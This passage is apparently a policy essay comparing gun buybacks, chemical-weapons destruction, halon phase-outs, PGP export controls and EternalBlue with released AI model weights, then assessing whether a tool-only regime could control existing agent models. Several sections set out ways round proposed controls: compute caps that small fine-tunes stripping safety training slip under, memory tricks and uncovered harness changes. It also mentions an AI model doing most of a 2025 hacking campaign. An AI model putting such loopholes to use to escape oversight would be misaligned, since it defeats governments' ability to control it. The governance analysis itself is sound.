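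The Australian government paid owners roughly A$300 million for about 640,000 guns and raised the money through a one-year increase in the national health levy. *Do Gun Buybacks Save Lives?* (Andrew Leigh and Christine Neill, 2010) estimates that this removed about a fifth of all guns in the country. The share of banned guns removed is less certain because several states had not registered rifles and shotguns.

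Researchers disagree about how many lives the reforms saved. Leigh and Neill compared states that gave up more guns per person with states that gave up fewer. They found that the buyback cut firearm suicides by almost 80%, with no significant change in other violent deaths. Their estimate for firearm homicides was similar but less precise. Wang-Sheng Lee and Sandy Suardi (2010) looked for a break in the long-run national trend in gun deaths and found little evidence of one.

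In 2016 Simon Chapman, Philip Alpers and Michael Jones reported that firearm deaths in Australia had fallen by 3% a year before the 1996 gun reforms and by 4.9% a year afterwards. However, suicides and homicides by other means fell faster still after 1996, so the researchers concluded that they could not attribute the change to the gun laws. They were more confident about mass shootings. Australia had 13 in the 18 years to 1996 and none with five or more victims for more than a decade afterwards. Mass shootings are rare, though, so even a long gap is weaker evidence of the laws' effect than it may seem.

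People could still buy permitted guns after the buyback, and by 2025 Australia had more than four million registered firearms, more than before Port Arthur. In December 2025 two gunmen killed 15 people at Bondi Beach in Sydney, and the federal government announced another buyback.

New Zealand banned most semi-automatic guns in April 2019, a month after a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. Owners could hand in the banned guns for payment until 20 December, and police collected about 60,000 and paid more than NZ$100 million. But New Zealand licensed gun owners without registering most of their guns, so estimates of the number of newly banned guns ranged from about 55,000 to 240,000. The scheme therefore removed somewhere between a quarter of them and nearly all. The Auditor-General concluded in 2020 that nobody could tell how effective the scheme had been without a better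 estimate.

Voluntary buybacks have a much worse record. American cities have often paid for guns without banning them, so a person could sell an old gun and buy a better one. Toshio Ferrazares, Joseph Sabia and Mark Anderson (2021) found no evidence that these programmes reduced gun crime. Australia and New Zealand had more success because the government destroyed the guns that owners handed in, and nobody could legally replace them with the same type.

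A buyback of model weights cannot work because sellers can keep a copy, and the payments would encourage them to make more. Suppose a government paid $500 for each copy of Kimi K3. A holder could put the compressed file on a new $100 drive in an afternoon, hand it in and make $400, then do it again. A limit of one payment per person would not help much, since the holder could give copies to friends to hand in.

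### Declared destruction of chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, requires member states to declare their chemical weapons and destroy them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to check the declarations and watch the destruction. On 7 July 2023 the United States destroyed the last munition in its declared stockpile, at a plant in Kentucky. OPCW (2023) reported that its inspectors had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile, 72,304.34 tonnes in all.

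Destroying the stocks declared under the Chemical Weapons Convention took 26 years. The treaty required states to finish by 2007, and members later extended the deadline to 2012. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*, Russia had declared roughly 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 30,000. Together they held almost all of the declared total, so the treaty's success depended heavily on two governments that wanted to get rid of their stocks. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the treaty.

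Declarations can miss existing stocks, as Syria's case shows. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under the threat of American air strikes, and declared chemical weapons at 26 locations, according to the Associated Press (2026). It handed over about 1,300 tonnes, which other countries helped to destroy, but the OPCW could never confirm that the declaration was complete. The OPCW later found that Syria's air force had used the nerve agent sarin and chlorine gas, and member states suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021.

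In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several sites, including rockets of the type used in the 2013 attack on Ghouta, near Damascus. UN News' *Syria* calls the cache significant. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs. Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons* reports that the OPCW's new head still considered the search urgent in October. A month later, Syria's state news agency, SANA, reported that inspectors had identified what was probably equipment for making or using chemical weapons.

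The inspectors made this progress because rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new authorities opened the sites and handed over more than 100,000 official documents. Syria had hidden bombs and rockets for more than a decade before that. A drive holding model weights would be far easier to hide than these weapons, which are bulky and leave chemical traces.

Model weights also lack a physical quantity that inspectors could use to verify destruction. Inspectors can weigh a nerve agent before it enters a destruction plant and compare the result with the declaration, so a missing tonne shows up in the accounts. Inspectors could watch someone erase a model, but no measurement would reveal whether the holder had another copy. Chemical stockpiles also belonged to governments that had signed a treaty, while thousands of private people hold model weights without having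 made any such commitment.

### Halons and managed reserves

Halons are fire-extinguishing gases that damage the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting substances, developed countries ended production and import of newly made halon 1301 in 1994. Production ended worldwide in 2010, according to the fire-safety consultancy Jensen Hughes. The treaty did not require owners to give up the halon they already had, but a European Union regulation of 2000 required them to take halon fire systems and extinguishers out of service by the end of 2003, except for critical uses.

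For the remaining uses, governments treated the gas in old fire systems as a reserve, or bank. When owners replaced a system, a recycler could recover the halon and sell it to someone who still needed it. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's advisers considered applications to produce more halon for essential uses in 1994, but none met the criteria, partly because stockpiled and recycled gas was sufficient. Australia has run a National Halon Bank since 1993. The Australian Department of Agriculture says that owners there have replaced or shut down most halon equipment since the mid-1990s, and that aviation and defence are the main remaining users.

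The Australian department says the treaty's controls cover only newly made halon. A working paper published by ICAO, the United Nations' civil aviation agency, says they also restrict recycled halon. The department's account fits the treaty's rules better, because recycled gas does not count towards a country's production and consumption limits. Users who had no alternative could bear a complete halt to production because recycling was not limited.

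The reserve may run out while aviation still needs it, since aircraft rely on halon 1301 to protect cargo compartments. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, parties to the treaty noted that the long-term supply is uncertain because key sectors still use the gas, recyclers have trouble shipping it across borders, and some owners have destroyed it to earn carbon credits. Governments discussed aviation's continued use of halon again in 2026, the International Institute for Sustainable Development reports. That year, 32 years after developed countries stopped production, a treaty panel was still tracking where the remaining stocks were (TEAP, 2026).

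Managed attrition suits halon because fighting fires uses it up and leaks slowly reduce the rest. Running a model does not use up its weights, even if it repeats a task a million times. The closest equivalent for weights is people losing interest in them or finding that old models do worse against newer defences, but neither destroys the files.

The size of the industry also matters. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) compares the roughly $10 billion market for chlorofluorocarbons, the best-known chemicals covered by the Montreal Protocol, with the $4 trillion value of the chipmaker Nvidia. Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was presenting a proposed treaty to halt AI development. The figures aren't directly comparable, because one is the size of a market and the other is a company's stock market value. But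 far more money depends on AI than ever depended on halons, so resistance to a phase-out would probably be much greater.

### PGP and the retreat from encryption controls

In June 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary computer users strong encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. It was soon on the internet and in use abroad. American law then classed strong encryption as a munition, so exporting it without a licence could be a crime. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and closed the case in January 1996 without charging him.

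US export controls on encryption software did not cover printed books. MIT Press published the source code of the encryption program PGP as a book in 1995, and anyone could take it abroad. Two years later, volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of printed pages of a newer version's code, corrected the scanning errors and rebuilt the program.

Companies could easily export encryption only if it was weak, generally with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine that tested about 90 billion keys a second. At that speed, trying every 40-bit key would take about 12 seconds. Each extra bit doubles the time, so trying every 128-bit key would take more than 10¹⁹ years.

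The Clinton administration moved commercial encryption off the munitions list in 1996 but still restricted its export. American companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors while the controls failed to keep strong encryption from anyone who wanted it. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. That year a federal appeals court also ruled that applying the export licensing rules to source code violated free speech, although it later withdrew the ruling so it could rehear the case. In January 2000 the administration allowed companies to export ordinary commercial products with keys of any length after a review.

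The export controls had some effect on what most people used, because they influenced the default settings in large companies' products, but they did not remove PGP from anyone's computer. Web browsers came in an American version with strong encryption and an international version with weak encryption, and many people abroad kept the version they had. Weak "export" settings lasted so long that researchers could still attack them in 2015 through a flaw called FREAK.

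Model weights resemble PGP because one download makes a full copy and American law can't reach a foreign copy. Their legal position is less clear, though, since people can read and discuss source code but can't read trillions of numbers in the same way. PGP also ran on a home computer, as small agents such as Meta's Muse Glimmer do, but the largest agent models need far more hardware. The government also had strong reasons to retreat from its controls on encryption, because banks and shops needed it to do business online. Officials might be less willing to retreat over a model that could attack power grids.

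### EternalBlue after the patch

EternalBlue is a program that breaks into Windows computers through a flaw in their file-sharing software. Press reports and security researchers attribute it to the US National Security Agency. Microsoft published a fix on 14 March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked the program on 14 April, after which nobody could withdraw it from circulation.

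On 12 May, 59 days after the fix, criminals released WannaCry, a ransomware program that used EternalBlue to spread by itself. Europol, the European Union's police agency, counted more than 200,000 victims in about 150 countries. In England, WannaCry disrupted about a third of the National Health Service's hospital and other trusts. A researcher slowed the outbreak by registering a web address that the program checked before attacking. Microsoft also published a fix for Windows XP, which it had stopped supporting three years earlier. Most infected machines, however, ran Windows 7 and had not installed the March update.

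A second attack, NotPetya, followed on 27 June. It entered through Ukrainian accounting software and caused about $10 billion in damage worldwide, according to a US government estimate. It used EternalBlue to spread to unpatched machines. It also stole passwords from memory and used them to log in to other machines, so one unpatched computer could expose patched ones on the same network.

In 2019 the security company ESET reported that attempts to use the exploit had reached a new high, and that around a million computers still exposed the outdated version of the file-sharing service to the internet. Some of those attempts probably came from companies testing their own networks, but two years of publicity and free updates had not removed all the targets.

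The update that fixed the flaws EternalBlue exploits protected far more people than any attempt to delete the leaked program could have. Like a frozen AI model, EternalBlue itself did not change, and it kept working against computers without the update but became useless against those that had it. One update closes the single family of flaws that EternalBlue exploits, but an agent can look for many different flaws, so no single update would stop it. EternalBlue is also easier to use than a large model because it needs no expensive hardware.

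### How the cases compare with model weights

The table covers the properties that most affected how each control worked. The last row describes the weights of a large agent model such as Kimi K3.

| Item | Can holders copy it? | Does it wear out? | Can officials detect it? | Does it need supplies? | Compensation | How much of the stock went |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US machine guns | No, but parts can convert other guns | Slowly | Yes, through a register | Ammunition | None; owners kept them | Very little |
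| US large magazines | No, but imports continued | Slowly | Hard to date | A gun and ammunition | None; owners kept them | Unknown |
| Banned guns, Australia | No | Slowly | Partly | Ammunition | About A$300 million | About a fifth of all guns |
| Banned guns, New Zealand | No | Slowly | Partly | Ammunition | Over NZ$100 million | A quarter to nearly all |
| Chemical weapons | No, but states can make more | Yes | Yes, with access to sites | Specialist storage | None; foreign aid for some states | All declared stocks |
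| Halons | No | Yes, through use and leaks | Partly | No | None; carbon credits for some | Most equipment, in Australia |
| PGP | Yes | No | Hardly | A home computer | None | None known |
| EternalBlue | Yes | No, but its targets disappear | In use, but not in storage | Vulnerable computers | None | None known |
| Large model weights | Yes | No | Hardly, in storage | Chips, memory and electricity | — | None known |

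No government removed a measurable share of the copies of any item that holders could duplicate. Export rules changed the products that big companies sold, and software updates reduced the number of computers that EternalBlue could attack, but the existing copies stayed in circulation.

Good records made a large difference in controlling physical goods. The machine-gun register showed officials the whole legal stock, and the OPCW could check the number of weapons destroyed against each declaration. Australia and New Zealand spent heavily without knowing how many banned guns they were looking for. Developers that publish weights don't know who downloads them, so a government that tried to control them later would be in a weaker position than New Zealand's.

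Large model weights are a little more like guns than PGP was, because a model such as Kimi K3 can't run without enough memory to hold it, just as a gun can't fire without ammunition. The comparison is imperfect because ammunition runs out, while a server can run a model for years on electricity alone. The chips that run these models are also bought by ordinary companies for many other purposes.

Removing existing stocks can also be slow. Australia collected its guns in a year, but destroying the chemical weapons took 26 years, and airlines still fly with halon. Open-weight developers have been matching closed models within months, so better models would keep entering circulation during a slow phase-out unless the rule also stopped new releases. Scher recognises a related problem with his own proposal, which would ban large training runs but still let people run models. He considers this adequate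 as long as nobody has trained a dangerous model. If somebody already has, he says, the line between what is banned and what is allowed has to move.

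## What could a tool-only regime do about the models already released?

No earlier control removed a measurable share of anything that holders could copy, so a tool-only regime would need another way to deal with weights already released. The two most detailed proposals for halting dangerous AI devote little space to this problem because they focus on models that nobody has trained yet.

### What the main proposals would do

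In *How to not build AGI*, the main policy chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre does not propose recalling or deleting published weights, and he does not settle whether a model released before the rules took effect would need a licence afterwards. He comes closest to addressing released models in a footnote, where he warns that a capability is "exceedingly difficult to roll back" once it has spread. He concludes that developers should stop before they build a dangerous system.

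*Keep the Future Human*, written in March 2025, seems to treat the models released by then as tolerable. Its chapter *Engineering the future* calls AI tools about as powerful as the best systems of the day "probably manageable" if people have the will and cooperate. It expects any capability to spread in the long run, because software is useful and easy to copy, and says society will need strong defences by then. But several open-weight models have since overtaken the best systems of March 2025.

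Some of Aguirre's rules would reach old models anyway. Strict liability would cover companies that host a dangerous agent as well as those that create one, so a firm selling access to Kimi K3 might have to pay for harm the model caused. End users would be exempt from this rule, although ordinary law would still apply to anyone who used K3 for a crime.

He also wants AI chips to need regular permission from a remote "governor", by default the company that sold them. If the governor withheld permission, the chips would stop running any model, including one released years earlier. But in the appendices to *Keep the Future Human*, he requires this permission only for clusters capable of 10¹⁸ operations a second, which he estimates is about 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips. K3 fits on eighteen H100s at four bits per weight, so a private server could run it with about 2% of the computing power that would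 trigger the requirement.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, deals with released weights more directly. It contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a halt in AI progress while people kept using current systems. The treaty would not create a tool-only regime, because existing agents could keep running. It would ban new training above 10²⁴ operations. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above that threshold, and had published the weights of many. The researchers consider it infeasible to stop people using those weights, but feasible to stop anyone modifying them heavily.

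Their draft therefore treats any training of a pre-treaty model as "post-training" and bans it above 10²³ operations. Between 10²² and 10²³, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run, which may use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission. An earlier version, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, set the same limit on modifying old models, as did MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026.

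The common approximation for training computation gives a rough idea of what these limits allow. For Kimi K3, which has 104 billion active weights, the ban would begin at

T = 10²³ / (6 × 1.04 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹¹ tokens,

or about 160 billion tokens of training data, and inspections at about 16 billion. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples of 10,000 tokens each would take about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a thousandth of the level at which inspectors become involved. The draft could therefore stop a large programme of reinforcement learning, but not a small one that removed K3's safety training.

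To enforce the regime, governments would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into monitored facilities within 120 days. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, which makes secret training of a large new model impractical. At that rate, the same cluster would reach the 10²³ limit for modifying old models in about 73 days. A group could therefore break the rule on modifying an old model much more easily than the rule on training a new one, at least with a model small enough to train on 16 chips, such as gpt-oss-120b.

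The cluster limit also incidentally restricts some use of the largest models. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and K3 takes up about 1,400 at four bits per weight. But the draft limits a cluster's speed, not its memory, so someone could keep part of K3 in a server's ordinary memory and accept slower output. The post-training cap also doesn't cover harness improvements, because they don't change the weights.

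Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan depends on acting early. They write that if someone has already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments would have to control running as well as training, with more invasive measures. Inspectors can tell training from running fairly easily, partly because training needs much faster connections between chips, but they would find it much harder to tell whether an existing model is doing something dangerous.

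### The argument that it is too late

The claim that a tool-only regime would come too late has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can recall the copies of a released model.
2. Some released models are agents, or become agents when someone adds a harness.
3. A tool-only regime succeeds only if no such agents are available.
4. Therefore, a tool-only regime adopted after these releases will fail.

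The first premise is close to certain for any widely downloaded model, because one surviving copy is enough to make more. But the argument needs a stronger claim, that nobody can prevent people from using the copies. That claim holds for agents that run on a laptop but is much less certain for the largest models. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 AI chips for running K3. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, concludes that people without such equipment are still far from being able to use a model they can download.

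The second premise is also sound. K3 has completed a long simulated attack by itself, which puts it in at least Aguirre's RT-2 tier. Some of the released models probably belong in RT-3, since CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which is newer than Aguirre's example of expert-level intelligence.

K3 finished the attack in only one of ten runs, so someone could argue that it isn't yet a real agent. A government could require more reliable performance in its legal definition of an agent, but it would then have to permit new models as capable as K3, because any definition has to classify models of the same ability the same way.

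The third premise is the weakest, because whether it holds depends on what the regime is for. If governments want to prevent a runaway advance to superintelligence, the existing models matter only if they can do much of the AI research themselves. If the aim is to keep companies from handing jobs and important decisions to machines, a rule that large employers obey would mostly succeed, even if some hobbyists ignored it. But if the aim is to keep autonomous hacking agents away from every criminal group, a few private copies are enough to make the rule fail.

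Aguirre mainly wants to prevent superintelligence and uncontrollable general agents, so the third premise misstates the purpose of his regime. It better fits his fear that powerful tools will give malicious people the help of experts, such as a team of chemists, who would refuse to work for them. A late regime could fail to prevent that and still achieve his other aims.

### The reply and its weakness

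Defenders of a late regime can reply that it should stop stronger agents and tolerate the weaker ones already released. On ExploitBench, the strongest closed models gained full control of the target for about half of the flaws, while K3 did so for none. Keeping models as capable as those closed ones off the internet would prevent a great deal of harm, even if K3 stayed there forever.

The weakness of this reply is that the models already released may be strong enough to do serious harm. An attacker with GLM-5.2 and a good harness could plausibly repeat, on a private server, the 2025 campaign in which Claude did most of the work. Better harnesses and lower running costs will add to the danger even if developers release no more models.

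There is less evidence that any released model could cause a catastrophe. Governments could settle part of this question before adopting a rule by downloading GLM-5.2 and K3 and putting them through the kind of malicious fine-tuning that OpenAI used on gpt-oss.

The reply also gets weaker each year the regime is delayed. A regime that took effect at the start of 2027 might have to tolerate K3.1 Pro and its contemporaries. If Peter Haigh's forecast for open models holds, a regime that took effect in 2028 might have to tolerate a model that can break into a well-defended network.

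A government that tolerates the models already released also has to defend against them. Scher and colleagues doubt that defence alone can cope with advanced AI. They expect AI to be able to attack critical computer systems before people have finished securing them, even if all of those systems can eventually be secured. The White House took a step towards better defence on 14 July 2026, when it announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects software flaws found with AI, checks them and passes them to government and infrastructure operators. Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures on how quickly the flaws were fixed.

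### Four ways to treat the stock

A government that adopted a tool-only rule could combine several of the options below.

| Option | What it would achieve | Main cost | Who would still have agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt existing models | Officials could concentrate on new releases | A rush to publish before the cut-off date | Anyone |
| Withdraw them from hosts and repositories | Most use of large models would end | Businesses, researchers and defenders would lose access | People with a copy and their own hardware |
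| Ban possession | Companies and casual users would give the models up | Searches of private computers and prosecutions of harmless people | People willing to break the law |
| Wait for attrition | Little, unless officials also track chips | Years of exposure | Anyone at first, then fewer as chips fail |

The easiest option is a limited exemption that lets people keep the files but forbids them to run the models unattended. A programmer could then use K3 in a harness that waits for approval of every command, which is tool use by any definition. Inspectors could check a company's logs for compliance, though not a private person's. The exemption would also need a list of exempt files. Every quantised copy has a different hash from the original, so officials would have to list thousands of conversions or trust what holders say about their files.

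Removing the models from hosts would cut their use the most, perhaps by 80% to 95% for the large models in the first few months. It would also take them away from defenders such as Hugging Face, which relied on GLM-5.2 to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by its attacker in July 2026. Governments could reduce this loss by licensing hosts to serve approved security teams. Commey suggests a similar emergency mode for closed models, with identified users, a separate workspace for each case and records that nobody can alter.

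The chip inspections that Scher and colleagues propose would make a withdrawal easier to enforce, because nearly every commercial host would be in a monitored facility. But inspectors would need to determine which model a host was running, which is harder than determining whether the host was training one.

A ban on possession would add little to what withdrawal had already achieved. Most companies would delete the files, and police could bring an extra charge against a criminal found with a copy. To find other holders, though, officials would have to search private computers. Scher and colleagues are willing to support very strict controls on data centres, but they think monitoring consumer computers may not be possible and say it would be morally undesirable. Government testers and university researchers would need exemptions, and each exempt copy could leak.

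A tool-only regime could limit the use of released models as the chips that run them wear out, even though the weights do not. Scher and colleagues expect AI chips to last only a few years and would have officials track every new one from the factory. If a fifth of the remaining untracked chips stopped working each year and nobody could replace them, about a third would be left after five years and a tenth after ten. K3's files would survive, but fewer and fewer machines outside the monitored facilities could run them.

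Falling prices make this harder. Aguirre cites a study in which the cost of a given amount of computing performance fell by about 30% a year. At that rate, the performance of 16 H100s, which cost $500,000 in 2025, would cost about $84,000 five years later. Scher and colleagues would restrict research into more efficient chips partly for this reason. Neither proposal would track the ordinary computers that run small agents such as Muse Glimmer, so neither would affect those agents.

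### Whom a withdrawal would delay

A rule that makes models harder to get slows down only those people who have no other way to get one. Commey builds a mathematical model of this effect. It compares sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, with the many scattered people who defend computer systems. If a developer withholds a model, members of each group eventually find a substitute by theft, by independent development or from a foreign release. The chance that they have one after t years is

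1 − e^(−λt),

where λ is the rate at which the group finds substitutes. In Commey's main example, λ is 0.95 a year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, 61% of adversaries and 50% of defenders would have a substitute. Publishing the weights would bring both figures to 100%, so it would help defenders more.

That result is not enough to decide whether to publish a model, because it leaves out casual wrongdoers. They rarely have the means to find a substitute, so they gain almost the full benefit of a public release. Commey therefore also counts casual misuse, the deterrent effect of built-in safety training, the help defenders get from wide access and the disadvantage of being unable to reverse a release. He then compares four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions.

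| Policy | Share of combinations in which it does best |
|---|---|
| Publish the weights with safety training | 43.6% |
| Give selected defenders the model first, then publish | 31.3% |
| Keep the model on controlled servers | 18.3% |
| Publish with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose for his assumptions, so they are not probabilities. When he narrowed or widened the ranges, the share for controlled servers varied from 7.7% to 32.3%. The model is more useful for showing which facts matter. For example, a head start for defenders helps only if they finish their repairs before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. With the rates in his main example, the chance of that is about 72% for a head start of 1.72 years, but would be about 7% for eleven days, the gap between Kimi K3's announcement and the publication of its weights.

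The same reasoning can help to judge a withdrawal of models already in circulation. For a case in which a hostile state already has an equivalent model, Commey's formula favours publishing the weights if

Δb + Δh − Δm > ρ × ΔI,

where Δb is the yearly gain from ordinary use, Δh is the harm that defenders prevent, Δm is the extra casual misuse, ΔI is the one-time cost of a release that nobody can reverse, and ρ is the rate at which the model discounts the future. His illustrative values are 0.26 for Δb, 0.21 for Δm and 0.13 for the whole right-hand side. A new release would therefore be worthwhile only if defenders prevented at least 0.08 units of harm a year.

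For a model already in circulation, the government can no longer prevent the one-time harm of release, so the right-hand side is zero. With these values, leaving the model with its hosts is slightly better than withdrawing it, even if it gives defenders no help. But this assumes that the built-in safety training deters 62% of casual misuse. If it deterred none, Δm would rise to about 0.60, and defenders would have to prevent about 0.34 units of harm a year to justify leaving the model available. Since anyone can remove safety training and share the result, the case for withdrawal depends heavily on how many casual wrongdoers use the altered copies, which nobody has measured.

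### Where governments and companies stood in 2026

American policy supported open-weight models and restricted Chinese competitors. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 endorsed open-weight models. In June 2026, a national security memorandum allowed agencies to adapt open-source systems where ordinary commercial access was unsuitable, and required them to ensure that no vendor or adversary could disable those systems. That requirement would be hard to reconcile with chips that a seller can switch off remotely, at least inside government.

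The dispute over open weights became public that July, shortly before Moonshot AI published K3. The American government accused the company of building K3 by distillation from Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5. TechRadar reported that Moonshot AI denied this. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the administration supported open-source AI but that "open source is not open season on American IP". *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*, an article by the venture capital firm Foundation Capital, mentions reports that the administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models.

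Companies answered within days with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July. The signatories compare open weights to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet and many military systems. They accept that unlawful copying from closed models is a problem, but want specific laws against it instead of sweeping restrictions. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that they also deny that relying on closed models is safe in itself, because outsiders can breach or misuse those too. Their position would leave already released models alone and allow new releases to continue.

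The signatories had commercial reasons as well. The letter began with 25 companies and groups, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* noted that the missing companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, led in closed models and would gain most from a crackdown. According to Foundation Capital, OpenAI and Google signed the next day, which makes commercial interest a weaker explanation for their initial absence. Willison counted 235 signatories by 2 August. OpenAI had taken a different position in 2023, when it told the Senate that it favoured licensing or registration for the most capable models.

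Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (August 2026) made a similar case, arguing that domestic rules against open-weight models would favour closed systems at home and leave other countries to lead in open ones. This is a strong objection to a rule that one country adopts alone, but it applies much less to a joint American and Chinese agreement like the one Scher and colleagues propose.

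Anthropic did not sign the letter and published its own statement. According to Commey, Anthropic favours regulation that becomes stricter as models become more capable. Such a rule could have required Z.ai to test GLM-5.2 before releasing it, but it would do little about a model that is already public, because only the hosts could apply new safeguards. Commey adds that two equally capable models can call for different decisions, for example if adversaries already have a substitute for one of them.

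China encouraged open weights while regulating AI services offered to the public at home. Its 2023 rules impose duties on content, data and privacy on companies that offer generative AI to the public, and some must pass security assessments. The rules do not cover research or a company's internal use. China's 2025 plan for global AI governance called for open-source communities across borders, and the chair's statement at the World AI Conference in July 2026 endorsed "responsible" open-source cooperation. Neither Chinese nor American policy gave its government control over copies of released models held abroad. Commey observes that American chip controls can slow the training of future models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained, and that Chinese rules give Beijing no power to recall copies held in other countries.
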